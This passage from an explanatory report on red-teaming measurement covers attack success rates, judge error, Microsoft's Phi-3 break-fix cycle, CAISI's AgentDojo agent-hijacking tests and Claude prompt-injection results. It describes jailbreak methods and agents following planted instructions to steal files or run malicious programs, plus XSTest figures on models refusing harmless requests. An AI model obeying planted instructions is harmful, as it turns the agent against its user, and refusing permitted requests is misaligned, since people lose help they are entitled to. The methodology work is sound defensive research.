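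If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.5 to 14.5 points. It doesn't include zero, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

However, five attempts with the same prompt, like the batches of attacks in the instruction experiment, aren't independent, because a prompt that works once is more likely to work again. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions gives the wrong standard error. The same problem arises when several questions are closely related. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard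 error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

If the correlation between two attempts with the same prompt is 0.5, then with five attempts per prompt the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. The interval then runs from a rise of 0.4 points to a fall of 18.4, so the team can't rule out that the filter had no effect.

Using the same prompts in both rounds can make the result more precise. Some prompts are strong against both versions and others are weak against both, so comparing each prompt with itself removes some of the variation. For each prompt, the team subtracts the success rate after the filter from the rate before it. The new standard error is the standard deviation of these 80 differences divided by √80. Each prompt contributes only one number, so this method also accounts for the repeated attempts. If the prompts'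 success rates in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, the interval no longer includes zero.

| How the team analyzes the same results | 95 percent interval for the fall |
|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 3.5 to 14.5 points |
| Attempts with the same prompt are correlated | −0.4 to 18.4 points |
| Attempts are correlated, and the team compares each prompt with itself | 2.3 to 15.7 points |

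The team can do the third analysis only if it has saved the results for each prompt, because the totals alone, 96 and 60, aren't enough.

These intervals treat the 80 prompts as a sample of many similar ones. According to the news site Executive Gov, NIST's publication AI 800-3 separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on a broader population of similar questions. If the team wanted to know about just these 80 prompts, only the randomness in the replies would matter, and the interval would run from about 5 to 13 points. That might be enough to check a replay set.

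Smaller improvements take many more prompts to detect. By Miller's sample-size formula, under the assumptions in the table's last row, the team would need about 90 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 9-point fall, and about 820 for a 3-point fall.

When a team tests many kinds of harm at once, the results for one of them may appear to improve by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that adjusts for all the comparisons, including any the team might want to leave out of its report.

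### Changing how attempts are counted

Confidence intervals don't help if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways to jailbreak a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds a string of characters to the prompt and refines that string over many steps. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 percent for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31 percent for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

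They had given it many more chances than they gave Greedy Coordinate Gradient, generating eight replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge marked that one. With Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they refined the prompt for 500 steps but generated only one reply at the end.

If an attack has an independent 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but readers can't tell from the two reported rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 chances, using the versions of the prompt it produces along the way.

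They also ran their own experiment to see how much the settings mattered, generating 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes replies more random). The chance that at least one of the 49 replies would succeed rose much more clearly with temperature. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from combining random replies with many attempts.

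Sending the same prompt many times can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated jailbreak. The Microsoft team took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unchanged to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had a success rate of 88 percent with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they are still a reason to require a new jailbreak to beat simple repetition.

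Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the Vicuna model. Rewriting the request succeeded for 64 percent of goals, and hiding it inside layers of fiction succeeded for 32 percent. They then cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and gave the fiction attack five replies instead of one. The rewriting attack's rate fell to 16 percent, and the fiction attack's rose to 66 percent. They didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance, but the reversal is large.

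In the invented example, the team could count a prompt as successful if any of its five attempts works. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the rates become:

- before the filter: 1 − (1 − 0.24)^5 = 74.6 percent;
- after the filter: 1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 = 55.6 percent.

The filter helps under either counting rule. But if the old report gives 24 percent of attempts and the new one gives 55.6 percent of prompts, a reader might conclude that the filter more than doubled the harm.

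The team shouldn't use this formula to convert an old rate. If about 24 percent of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, the any-of-five rate would also be about 24 percent, not 74.6 percent. The team needs the log of individual attempts to know which rate it would have found. It also needs to know whether testers stopped after the first success, because they would then have skipped the remaining attempts.

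The two counting rules can give opposite answers about whether a mitigation helped. In another invented case, a team has 100 prompts, of which 20 always work and 80 never do. After a mitigation, every prompt has a 10 percent chance of working on each attempt. The success rate per attempt falls from 20 to 10 percent, but the chance that a prompt works at least once in five attempts rises from 20 to 41 percent. The mitigation makes a customer who asks once safer on average, but it also makes an attacker who keeps trying more likely to succeed.

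*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both the attack success rate per attempt and the cumulative rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter rule that requires an attack to succeed repeatedly, so the success rate falls as the number of required successes rises.

### Checking that the prompts are harmful

If the prompts don't ask for anything harmful, a high success rate doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, 10 for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31 to 52 percent of them. For some categories, including adult content, the rates reached 80 to 94 percent.

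Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They compared the 10 prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy and concluded that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails for particular groups, without asking it to do so. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that it would clearly have violated the policy to answer, so a judge that counted every answered prompt as a successful attack could give a high success rate to a model that was following the policy.

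Bad prompts can also make a mitigation look better than it is. Suppose 20 of the pharmacy team's 80 prompts are ordinary questions about safe doses, and the judge counts any answer with a dose as harmful. A filter that blocks all answers about doses would lower the success rate partly by blocking useful answers. If the team finds such prompts after the second round, it should remove them from both rounds' results.

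Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates for different kinds of harm unless the prompts are similarly difficult or reflect real use. If the success rate is 15 percent for dangerous doses and 5 percent for self-harm, the chatbot may be better at handling self-harm, or the team may have written weaker prompts about it.

Reusing the same prompts doesn't guarantee a valid comparison between two versions of a model, since the developer may have trained the newer version on them. A comparison can sometimes be valid even when the prompts differ. For example, a team testing for toxic speech in English and French would need different prompts, and perhaps a different judge, but the same definition of toxic speech for both languages.

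### When the judge makes different mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful reply, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a harmless reply as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes affect the success rate. In simplified terms:

expected reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The catch rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful.

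The researchers give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50 percent. The judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the reported rates average 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second because the judge makes different errors on each system. It correctly flags 76 percent of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones. For the second system, those figures are 90 percent and 30 percent. A team that checked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

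In the pharmacy example, suppose the true success rates are 24 percent before the filter and 15 percent after it. The judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies in both rounds, but its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. The reported rates are:

- before the filter: 0.90 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 25.4 percent;
- after the filter: 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 26.3 percent.

The filter prevented more than a third of the harmful replies, yet the reported rate rose slightly.

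The false-alarm rate can rise even if nobody changes the judge, because a mitigation can change how the system writes. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defense for models that process audio, includes a human check of 500 judged replies. The automated judge raised 43 false alarms and missed three harmful replies. In all 43 cases, the model had clearly refused and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a safer alternative. If the pharmacy's filter replaced dangerous answers with a refusal and advice on safe storage, a similar judge could wrongly flag the advice as harmful.

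According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a safety judge that counted some replies as compliance even though the model had refused before offering generic suggestions.

Some studies suggest that automated judges often misjudge the replies that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the attack and the model. However, the sample included only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so it left out most of the easy refusals. A judge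 would probably be more accurate over a whole exercise. The researchers also didn't test how defenses affect judges, which would be more directly relevant to mitigations.

Changing the type of judge can greatly change the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when any reply without refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7 percent when a language model assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 replies from one of the models, 31 contained no refusal phrases but only translated the request back into English without answering it.

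Using the same judge doesn't make two results comparable if the team gives it different information each time. *SoK* (2025) reports a test in which researchers gave one judge the same saved replies twice. The judge marked 83 to 94 percent of them as harmful, depending on the model, when it saw the full attack prompt alongside each reply, but only 3 to 18 percent when it saw the original harmful request instead.

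An imperfect judge can still be useful if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the pharmacy team's judge had kept its 90 percent catch rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate in both rounds. The true fall of 9 points would have appeared as a fall of about 7.7, which is too small but in the right direction. A team that only wants to know whether a mitigation helped can accept some error, as long as it has good evidence that the error rates are stable.

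### Correcting for judge error

A team can also correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that researchers originally developed for imperfect tests, such as medical ones. Applied to attacks, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the pharmacy team, this gives (25.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 24 percent, before the filter and (26.25 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 15 percent, after it. The team has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version. If it used the 5 percent false-alarm rate for both, it would get 25 percent for the second round and still conclude that the filter had failed.

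To estimate these error rates, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. Using a sample adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in their confidence interval. If people labeled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies from each version, the uncertainty in the corrected fall of 9 points would be about ±12 points, even if the attempts were independent. The team would know that its original comparison was misleading, but it couldn't confidently say that the filter worked.

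With only 800 replies across the two rounds, people should probably judge them all. They should use the same written definition and not know which version produced each reply. Correcting an automated judge makes more sense when there are many thousands of replies and the team can label a large sample.

### A checklist for comparable rounds

Existing guidance doesn't fully cover these decisions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document for automated evaluations, but the document excludes red teaming. The table below lists the main conditions a team should keep the same between rounds, and the details it should record in case they change.

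| Item | Keep the same | Record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Everything except the mitigation | Model version, system prompt, filter settings and connected data |
| Other changes | No other changes between rounds, if possible | What changed, when and why |
| Harm definition | Written criteria, including rules for borderline replies | Exact wording and any later decisions about borderline cases |
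| Prompts | Exact wording and order | Where each prompt came from, related prompts, and whether developers saw them |
| Tester access and effort | Access route, knowledge of the system, instructions, tools and time | Hours, number of queries and any lost time |
| Attempts | Number per prompt, model settings and rule for stopping | Every prompt and reply, including failures |
| Judge | Version, instructions and the information it receives | Catch rate and false-alarm rate for each system version |
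| Counting rule | What counts as one success and what the team divides by | Results per attempt and per prompt |

Tester effort matters less with a fixed set of prompts, because the testers have already written the attacks. When people or automated attackers write new ones, the team also needs to give them the same time and instructions in each test, since the wording of the instructions alone can change the success rate.

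The settings include temperature. Miller advises against lowering it to make replies vary less, unless the team wants to study the system at the lower temperature. Lowering it can change the system's behavior without making the estimate more precise. If customers use the chatbot at a temperature of 0.8, the team should usually test it at 0.8 in both rounds.

A team that saved every prompt and reply can later apply a new definition, judge or counting rule to the old results. But if it didn't record the model version or the filter settings, it may never be able to recreate the system it tested. Chouldechova and colleagues couldn't answer their questions about counting by reanalyzing existing logs, so they ran new experiments. A team with little time should therefore save the full configuration and the individual replies before working on summary statistics.

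If something changes between rounds, the team can often still make a narrower comparison. If it doubles the attempts per prompt from five to ten in the second round, it can compare the rounds using only the first five. If both the model and the filter have changed, it can say whether the whole system became safer on these prompts.

### Testing both versions side by side

The strongest comparison comes from running the old and new versions at the same time, with the same prompts, settings and judge. Comparing a new result with an old report is weaker because other things may have changed in the meantime. For instance, the judge may be a commercial model that its provider has updated without telling users. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes proprietary models from its targets partly for this reason.

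Suppose the pharmacy's old report gives an attack success rate of 24 percent, and the chatbot with its new filter now has a rate of 15 percent. The team retests the old version and gets 18 percent. Apart from chance, the filter can account for only 3 points of the 9-point drop. The other 6 must come from something else, such as an updated judge or a change in the data that both versions use. Without retesting the old version, the team would have attributed too much of the drop to the filter.

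Running both versions together also lets the team alternate between them, so that a temporary fault or a busy server affects both. The team can also give human judges the replies in random order without saying which version produced them. Similarly, in *SARSteer*'s human check, the people labeling the replies didn't know which model or defense had produced them.

For newly written attacks, the team can randomly assign each tester to one version and give both groups the same amount of time, so practice on the old version can't improve the results against the new one. Random assignment won't make two small groups equally skilled, but it stops coordinators from assigning the best testers to one version.

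If the old version is no longer available but the mitigation is a filter, the team can test the current version with and without the filter. This would show what the filter does now, but not how much the whole system has changed since the first round.

If that isn't possible, the team can have the current judge assess both the old saved replies and the new ones. This removes differences caused by a changed judge or definition, but not those caused by changes in the model's settings or the data it used. The team would also need to check the judge's errors on both sets of replies.

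Side-by-side testing doesn't correct for a poor set of prompts or a judge that treats the two versions differently. It also measures the mitigation only against the attacks the team ran, and attackers may adapt once they encounter the mitigation.

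## Repeated exercises on one system: Phi-3 and the US government's agent tests

A mitigation can stop every attack a team has saved and still fail against a new one. Two published cases show why teams need to test with both saved and new attacks. In 2024, Microsoft repeatedly attacked and retrained its Phi-3 language models and measured a large fall in harmful replies to its red team's prompts. In January 2025, a US government institute found new attacks that worked against a model that had resisted known ones well.

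### Phi-3: attack, retrain, repeat

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models in April 2024. They are small for language models, and the smallest can run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how the company made them safer through a "break-fix" cycle. Each cycle had five stages:

1. Staff assembled safety training data.
2. They trained the model further on these data.
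3. They ran automated tests and chose the most promising versions as release candidates.
4. Microsoft's AI red team attacked the candidates.
5. Staff used the results of the tests and the attacks to identify weaknesses and decide what data to add next.

If the red team found that a candidate model would write phishing emails, the training staff could build a dataset of similar requests with suitable refusals. They could use it for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies, or for direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. They chose whichever method worked better. They also mixed the safety data with ordinary training data and checked the model's general quality, since a model that refuses phishing requests but writes poor emails wouldn't be very useful.

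The red team worked independently of the training staff. It tested for harms such as hate speech, violence, sexual content and help with cybercrime, and its categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data. This separation made it harder for the training staff to prepare the model for a particular test. The red team imitated two kinds of user in two settings:

| User | Single prompts | Conversations |
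|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled: asks for harmful content directly | Plain requests in English | GPT-4 plays the user and keeps asking |
| Intermediate: tries to get around the safeguards | The same requests, disguised with common encodings or public jailbreaks | Testers lead up to the harmful request gradually, by hand |

PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming software, automated much of this work, and people checked its scores and corrected them where necessary. The four scenarios are a good basis for repeated rounds because they specify who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. But Haider and colleagues say only that they repeated the cycle "multiple times", without giving the number of rounds or the results of each.

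### What the 75 percent reduction shows

Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful content fell by 75 percent on average.

The prompts stayed the same, so the drop is evidence that the safety training worked against them. For this comparison, the paper doesn't give the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the model settings or how staff judged the replies. This makes it hard to check whether other conditions also stayed the same, and readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Haider and colleagues also warn that the percentages of harmful replies are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to elicit harm. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer harmful replies, both before and after the training.

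Haider and colleagues describe comparing models with and without safety alignment, which suggests that the "before" models had received no safety training at all. If so, the 75 percent reduction reflects all of Microsoft's safety work on the models. The researchers also claim that repeating the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. That is plausible, but testing it would require results from the end of the first round. If harmful replies had already fallen by 70 percent by then, the later rounds would have added little against these prompts.

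Microsoft built some of its training datasets in response to the red team's reports. If the final test included the prompts behind those reports, the models may have learned to refuse those prompts and close variations without becoming much safer in general. Haider and colleagues don't say whether they kept any prompts out of training.

They also used a set of safety benchmarks to compare release candidates, then published the chosen candidates' scores on the same benchmarks. This tends to make the chosen candidates look slightly safer than they are. Suppose ten candidates would each give a harmful reply to 10 percent of prompts in the long run. On a test of 500 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten rates will average about 8 percent. A team that picks that candidate and publishes its score will,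 on average, report a rate about 2 points too low. Testing the chosen candidate again on new prompts would remove the bias.

### A later round on Phi-3.5

In August 2024, Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, which handle more languages than Phi-3. Its staff reran the automated English tests, in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another. For the smallest model, the share of jailbreak conversations that produced some harm fell from 12.3 percent with Phi-3 to 11.9 percent with Phi-3.5. The share in which the model wrote a seriously harmful summary rose from 10.0 to 11.9 percent. Readers would need the number of conversations to tell whether either change was more than chance.

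The red team also widened its scope beyond English, the only language in which it had tested the original models. Fluent speakers tested a larger Phi-3.5 model by hand in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English as the baseline. They translated the same prompts into each language, so any difference in the results would probably come from the language rather than the requests. The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role play over several turns produced violent content, sexual content, hate speech and fake news in every language.

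This was a different model from the ones in the 75 percent comparison, so the finding doesn't show that the earlier fixes had failed. Including English was useful because, without that baseline, the team could have mistaken a general weakness for a problem with translation.

### Harmless requests that the models refused

A model can avoid every harmful reply by refusing to answer anything. Haider and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The table includes Microsoft's earlier model Phi-2 and a version of Meta's Llama 3.

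| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Phi-3-small refused the largest share of harmful prompts, but it also refused 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Haider and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The tradeoff isn't fixed, though, since Llama 3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only 6 of the harmless ones, compared with Phi-3-medium's 31. The researchers say that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which seems to understate the difference in favor of their own model.

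The Phi-3 paper gives no XSTest scores for the model before its safety training, so readers can't tell how many of the unnecessary refusals came from the cycle. A before-and-after comparison of harmful replies needs a matching comparison of refusals of harmless requests. Unnecessary refusals are still a problem for developers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in cybersecurity tests of the company's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

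### The government's tests of agent hijacking

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. The attack can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as a single input and can't reliably separate them.

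*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes experiments on this problem. CAISI is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the experiments. Its staff tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

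The US government's agent tests used AgentDojo, a public test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task from the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. This criterion is clearer than whether a reply is offensive, because it depends on whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending money.

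CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before they used it. They fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. These changes made the test more useful, but anyone comparing CAISI's results with earlier AgentDojo scores would need to rerun the older models on the revised version.

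The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the original version had. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. They developed these on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one, so the upgrade would have looked like a success if CAISI had tested only the existing attacks.

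Setting some tasks aside for measurement makes the 81 percent more convincing, because the red team couldn't have tailored its attacks to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular agent.

The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attacks. The upgrade may still have helped. To find out how much it helped against determined attackers, CAISI would have had to give red teamers the same amount of time to write attacks for the original version, then compare the two rates. CAISI also didn't report how many hours the red team spent, so a later team couldn't match the effort on a newer model.

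### What an average success rate leaves out

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but rates varied widely between tasks. The file theft would be very serious but rarely succeeded, while running a malicious program was both serious and often successful.

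An average can therefore improve without users becoming much safer. With five tasks of equal weight, a mitigation that stopped only the harmless email could lower the average by as much as 20 points. A team comparing rounds should report each task separately and decide in advance which ones matter most.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. A fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, so some probably had almost no chance of working, while others worked nearly every time.

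The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for a later model. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with 100 would have been about 99 percent.

### One test on two versions of Claude

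In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports several hijacking tests on both that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. One test uses a fixed set of attacks. In the others, a program or professional red teamers refined the attacks, and the model writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting. The coding, computer and browser results are for models without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

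| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks: chance of at least one success | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding: share of attempts that succeeded | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding: scenarios with any success | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use: share of attempts that succeeded | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use: scenarios with any success | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
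| Browser: share of attempts that succeeded | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browser: scenarios with any success | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better on every measure, but how much better depends on the measure. In the coding test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell by more than 90 percent, while the number of scenarios in which the attacker could succeed fell by less than half.

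Settings also affect the results. When extended thinking was switched off, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 7.03 to 17.44 percent in the coding test but fell from 31.5 to 17.8 percent in the browser test. A team that changed this setting between rounds could make the model look much safer or much less safe.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security", so it also uses attackers that adapt. But the attacker in its coding test had adapted to an earlier group of models, and Anthropic used it unchanged on the newest ones. This is closer to replaying old attacks than to writing new ones, and it may favor a new model with different weaknesses. For earlier system cards, Anthropic also offered people rewards for attacking its latest model directly. It was still setting up that program for Opus 5 when it published the card, and promised to add the results later.

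The source of the attacks can also distort a comparison between companies. The attacks in the fixed set came from a red-teaming competition in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable with the others. Opus 5's 2.0 percent also isn't comparable with the 33.6 percent that Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5, because those figures come from different benchmarks.

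With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, none of the 1,290 attempts to attack Opus 5 in the browser test succeeded (129 scenarios with ten attempts each). The true chance of success, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 1,290 attempts, that gives an upper limit of about 0.23 percent. If the ten attempts in a scenario mostly succeed or fail together, it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent for the chance of breaking a scenario.

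### Combining saved attacks with new ones

The CAISI and Anthropic tests give teams good reason to combine a replay set with fresh attacks and report the two results separately. The replay set shows whether the developer has fixed the known faults. The fresh attacks show how hard it is to find new ones, provided the team states how much effort it put in.

A replay set that contains only successful attacks will exaggerate the effect of any mitigation. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's team sends 1,000 prompts, each with a 20 percent chance of producing a dangerous dose, and saves the about 200 that succeed. If it sends those 200 prompts to the same chatbot again, only about 40 will succeed. The success rate has fallen from 100 to 20 percent without any mitigation. To avoid this mistake, the team should rerun the saved attacks on the old version at the same time as the new one. It should also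 save some failed attacks, because a mitigation can create new weaknesses.

The team can then divide the replay set in half. The developer uses one half to build the mitigation, and the red team holds back the other until the retest. Variations on the same attack should stay in the same half. If the developer has already worked with six versions of a role-play prompt, a seventh in the retest wouldn't test the mitigation much.

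The team should record how much effort the testers put into the fresh attacks and what they knew about the mitigation. Testers who know how a new filter works may break it faster, so the team also needs to say which kind of attacker it had in mind.

Finally, the team needs a fixed set of harmless requests on the same subjects as the attacks. For the pharmacy, these might be ordinary questions about safe doses. General questions about history or cooking would not reveal the filter's most likely side effect, which is blocking harmless questions about medicines.

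In this invented example, the developer has added a filter, the team has tried each saved attack ten times, and similar groups of testers have spent 40 hours attacking each version:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks that the developer saw | 45% succeeded | 3% succeeded |
| Saved attacks that the red team kept back | 44% succeeded | 22% succeeded |
| New attacks found in 40 hours of testing | 12 | 9 |
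| Harmless questions about doses | 2% refused | 11% refused |

If the team reported only the first row, the filter would seem to have nearly solved the problem. The second row suggests that the developer tuned the filter to attacks it had already seen, and that the filter blocks only about half of the others. The third row suggests that new attacks are nearly as easy to find as before, although the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance. Customers also lose more useful answers than before, as the last row shows. The developer would probably want to revise the filter before releasing it.

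After the round, the team can add the new attacks to the replay set as a separate, dated group with its own rate. Once a system stops nearly all of the original attacks, replaying them can't show much further improvement, but the team can still use them to check that an old fault hasn't returned.

### Bounded rounds and continuous testing

Even a well-designed round covers a limited period, and some researchers think red teaming should be ongoing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, because users, threats and the system's surroundings keep changing. They recommend continuous monitoring after release, including for gradual changes in behavior that ordinary technical measures might miss.

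Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect the work never to end. They cite theoretical and experimental results indicating that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They think continual rounds of attack and defense may work better than a single round.

Majumdar and colleagues also want a wider scope. They think red teams focus too much on finished models, when many failures begin with earlier decisions or appear only in use. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During the data stage, it might look for groups of people missing from the data. At retirement, it might check what happens to stored personal information and whether users can move safely to a replacement.

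The red team might help most at the pharmacy chatbot's inception. If it persuaded the company to send all questions about doses to a pharmacist, it could prevent more harm than any filter. A team that received only the finished chatbot might never suggest this.

Majumdar and colleagues support their proposal with arguments and earlier research, not with an experiment comparing it with narrower testing. They acknowledge the proposal would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. Still, the examples of filters, retrieved documents and agents suggest they are right that the system around the model matters.

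The main defense of bounded rounds is that continuous testing needs fixed points for comparison. Suppose the pharmacy's monitoring finds 30 dangerous answers among 10,000 conversations in June and 45 among 20,000 in July. The rate has fallen from 0.30 to 0.23 percent, perhaps because the chatbot became safer or because new customers asked more questions about opening hours. The team can't tell which from monitoring alone. If it has a dated round from June, it can send the same prompts again in July under the same settings and see whether the chatbot's behavior has changed.

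Similarly, a team can say that a system has drifted only if it knows how the system behaved before. Exercises with a wider scope still need a record, although it will sometimes consist of a decision and the reasons for it instead of a success rate. For example, if the company decides at inception that the chatbot may answer questions about doses, a dated note of its assumptions lets a later team check whether they still hold.

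Bounded rounds miss whatever happens between them, so the two approaches work best together. Monitoring can catch a new kind of attack the day it appears, and the team can add it to the next round. After every update, or even every night, the team can also rerun the half of the replay set that developers have already seen. The other half should stay out of this routine, because developers who see the same test results every day will gradually fit the system to them, even unintentionally. The team will need some attacks the developers haven't seen when the next dated round begins.
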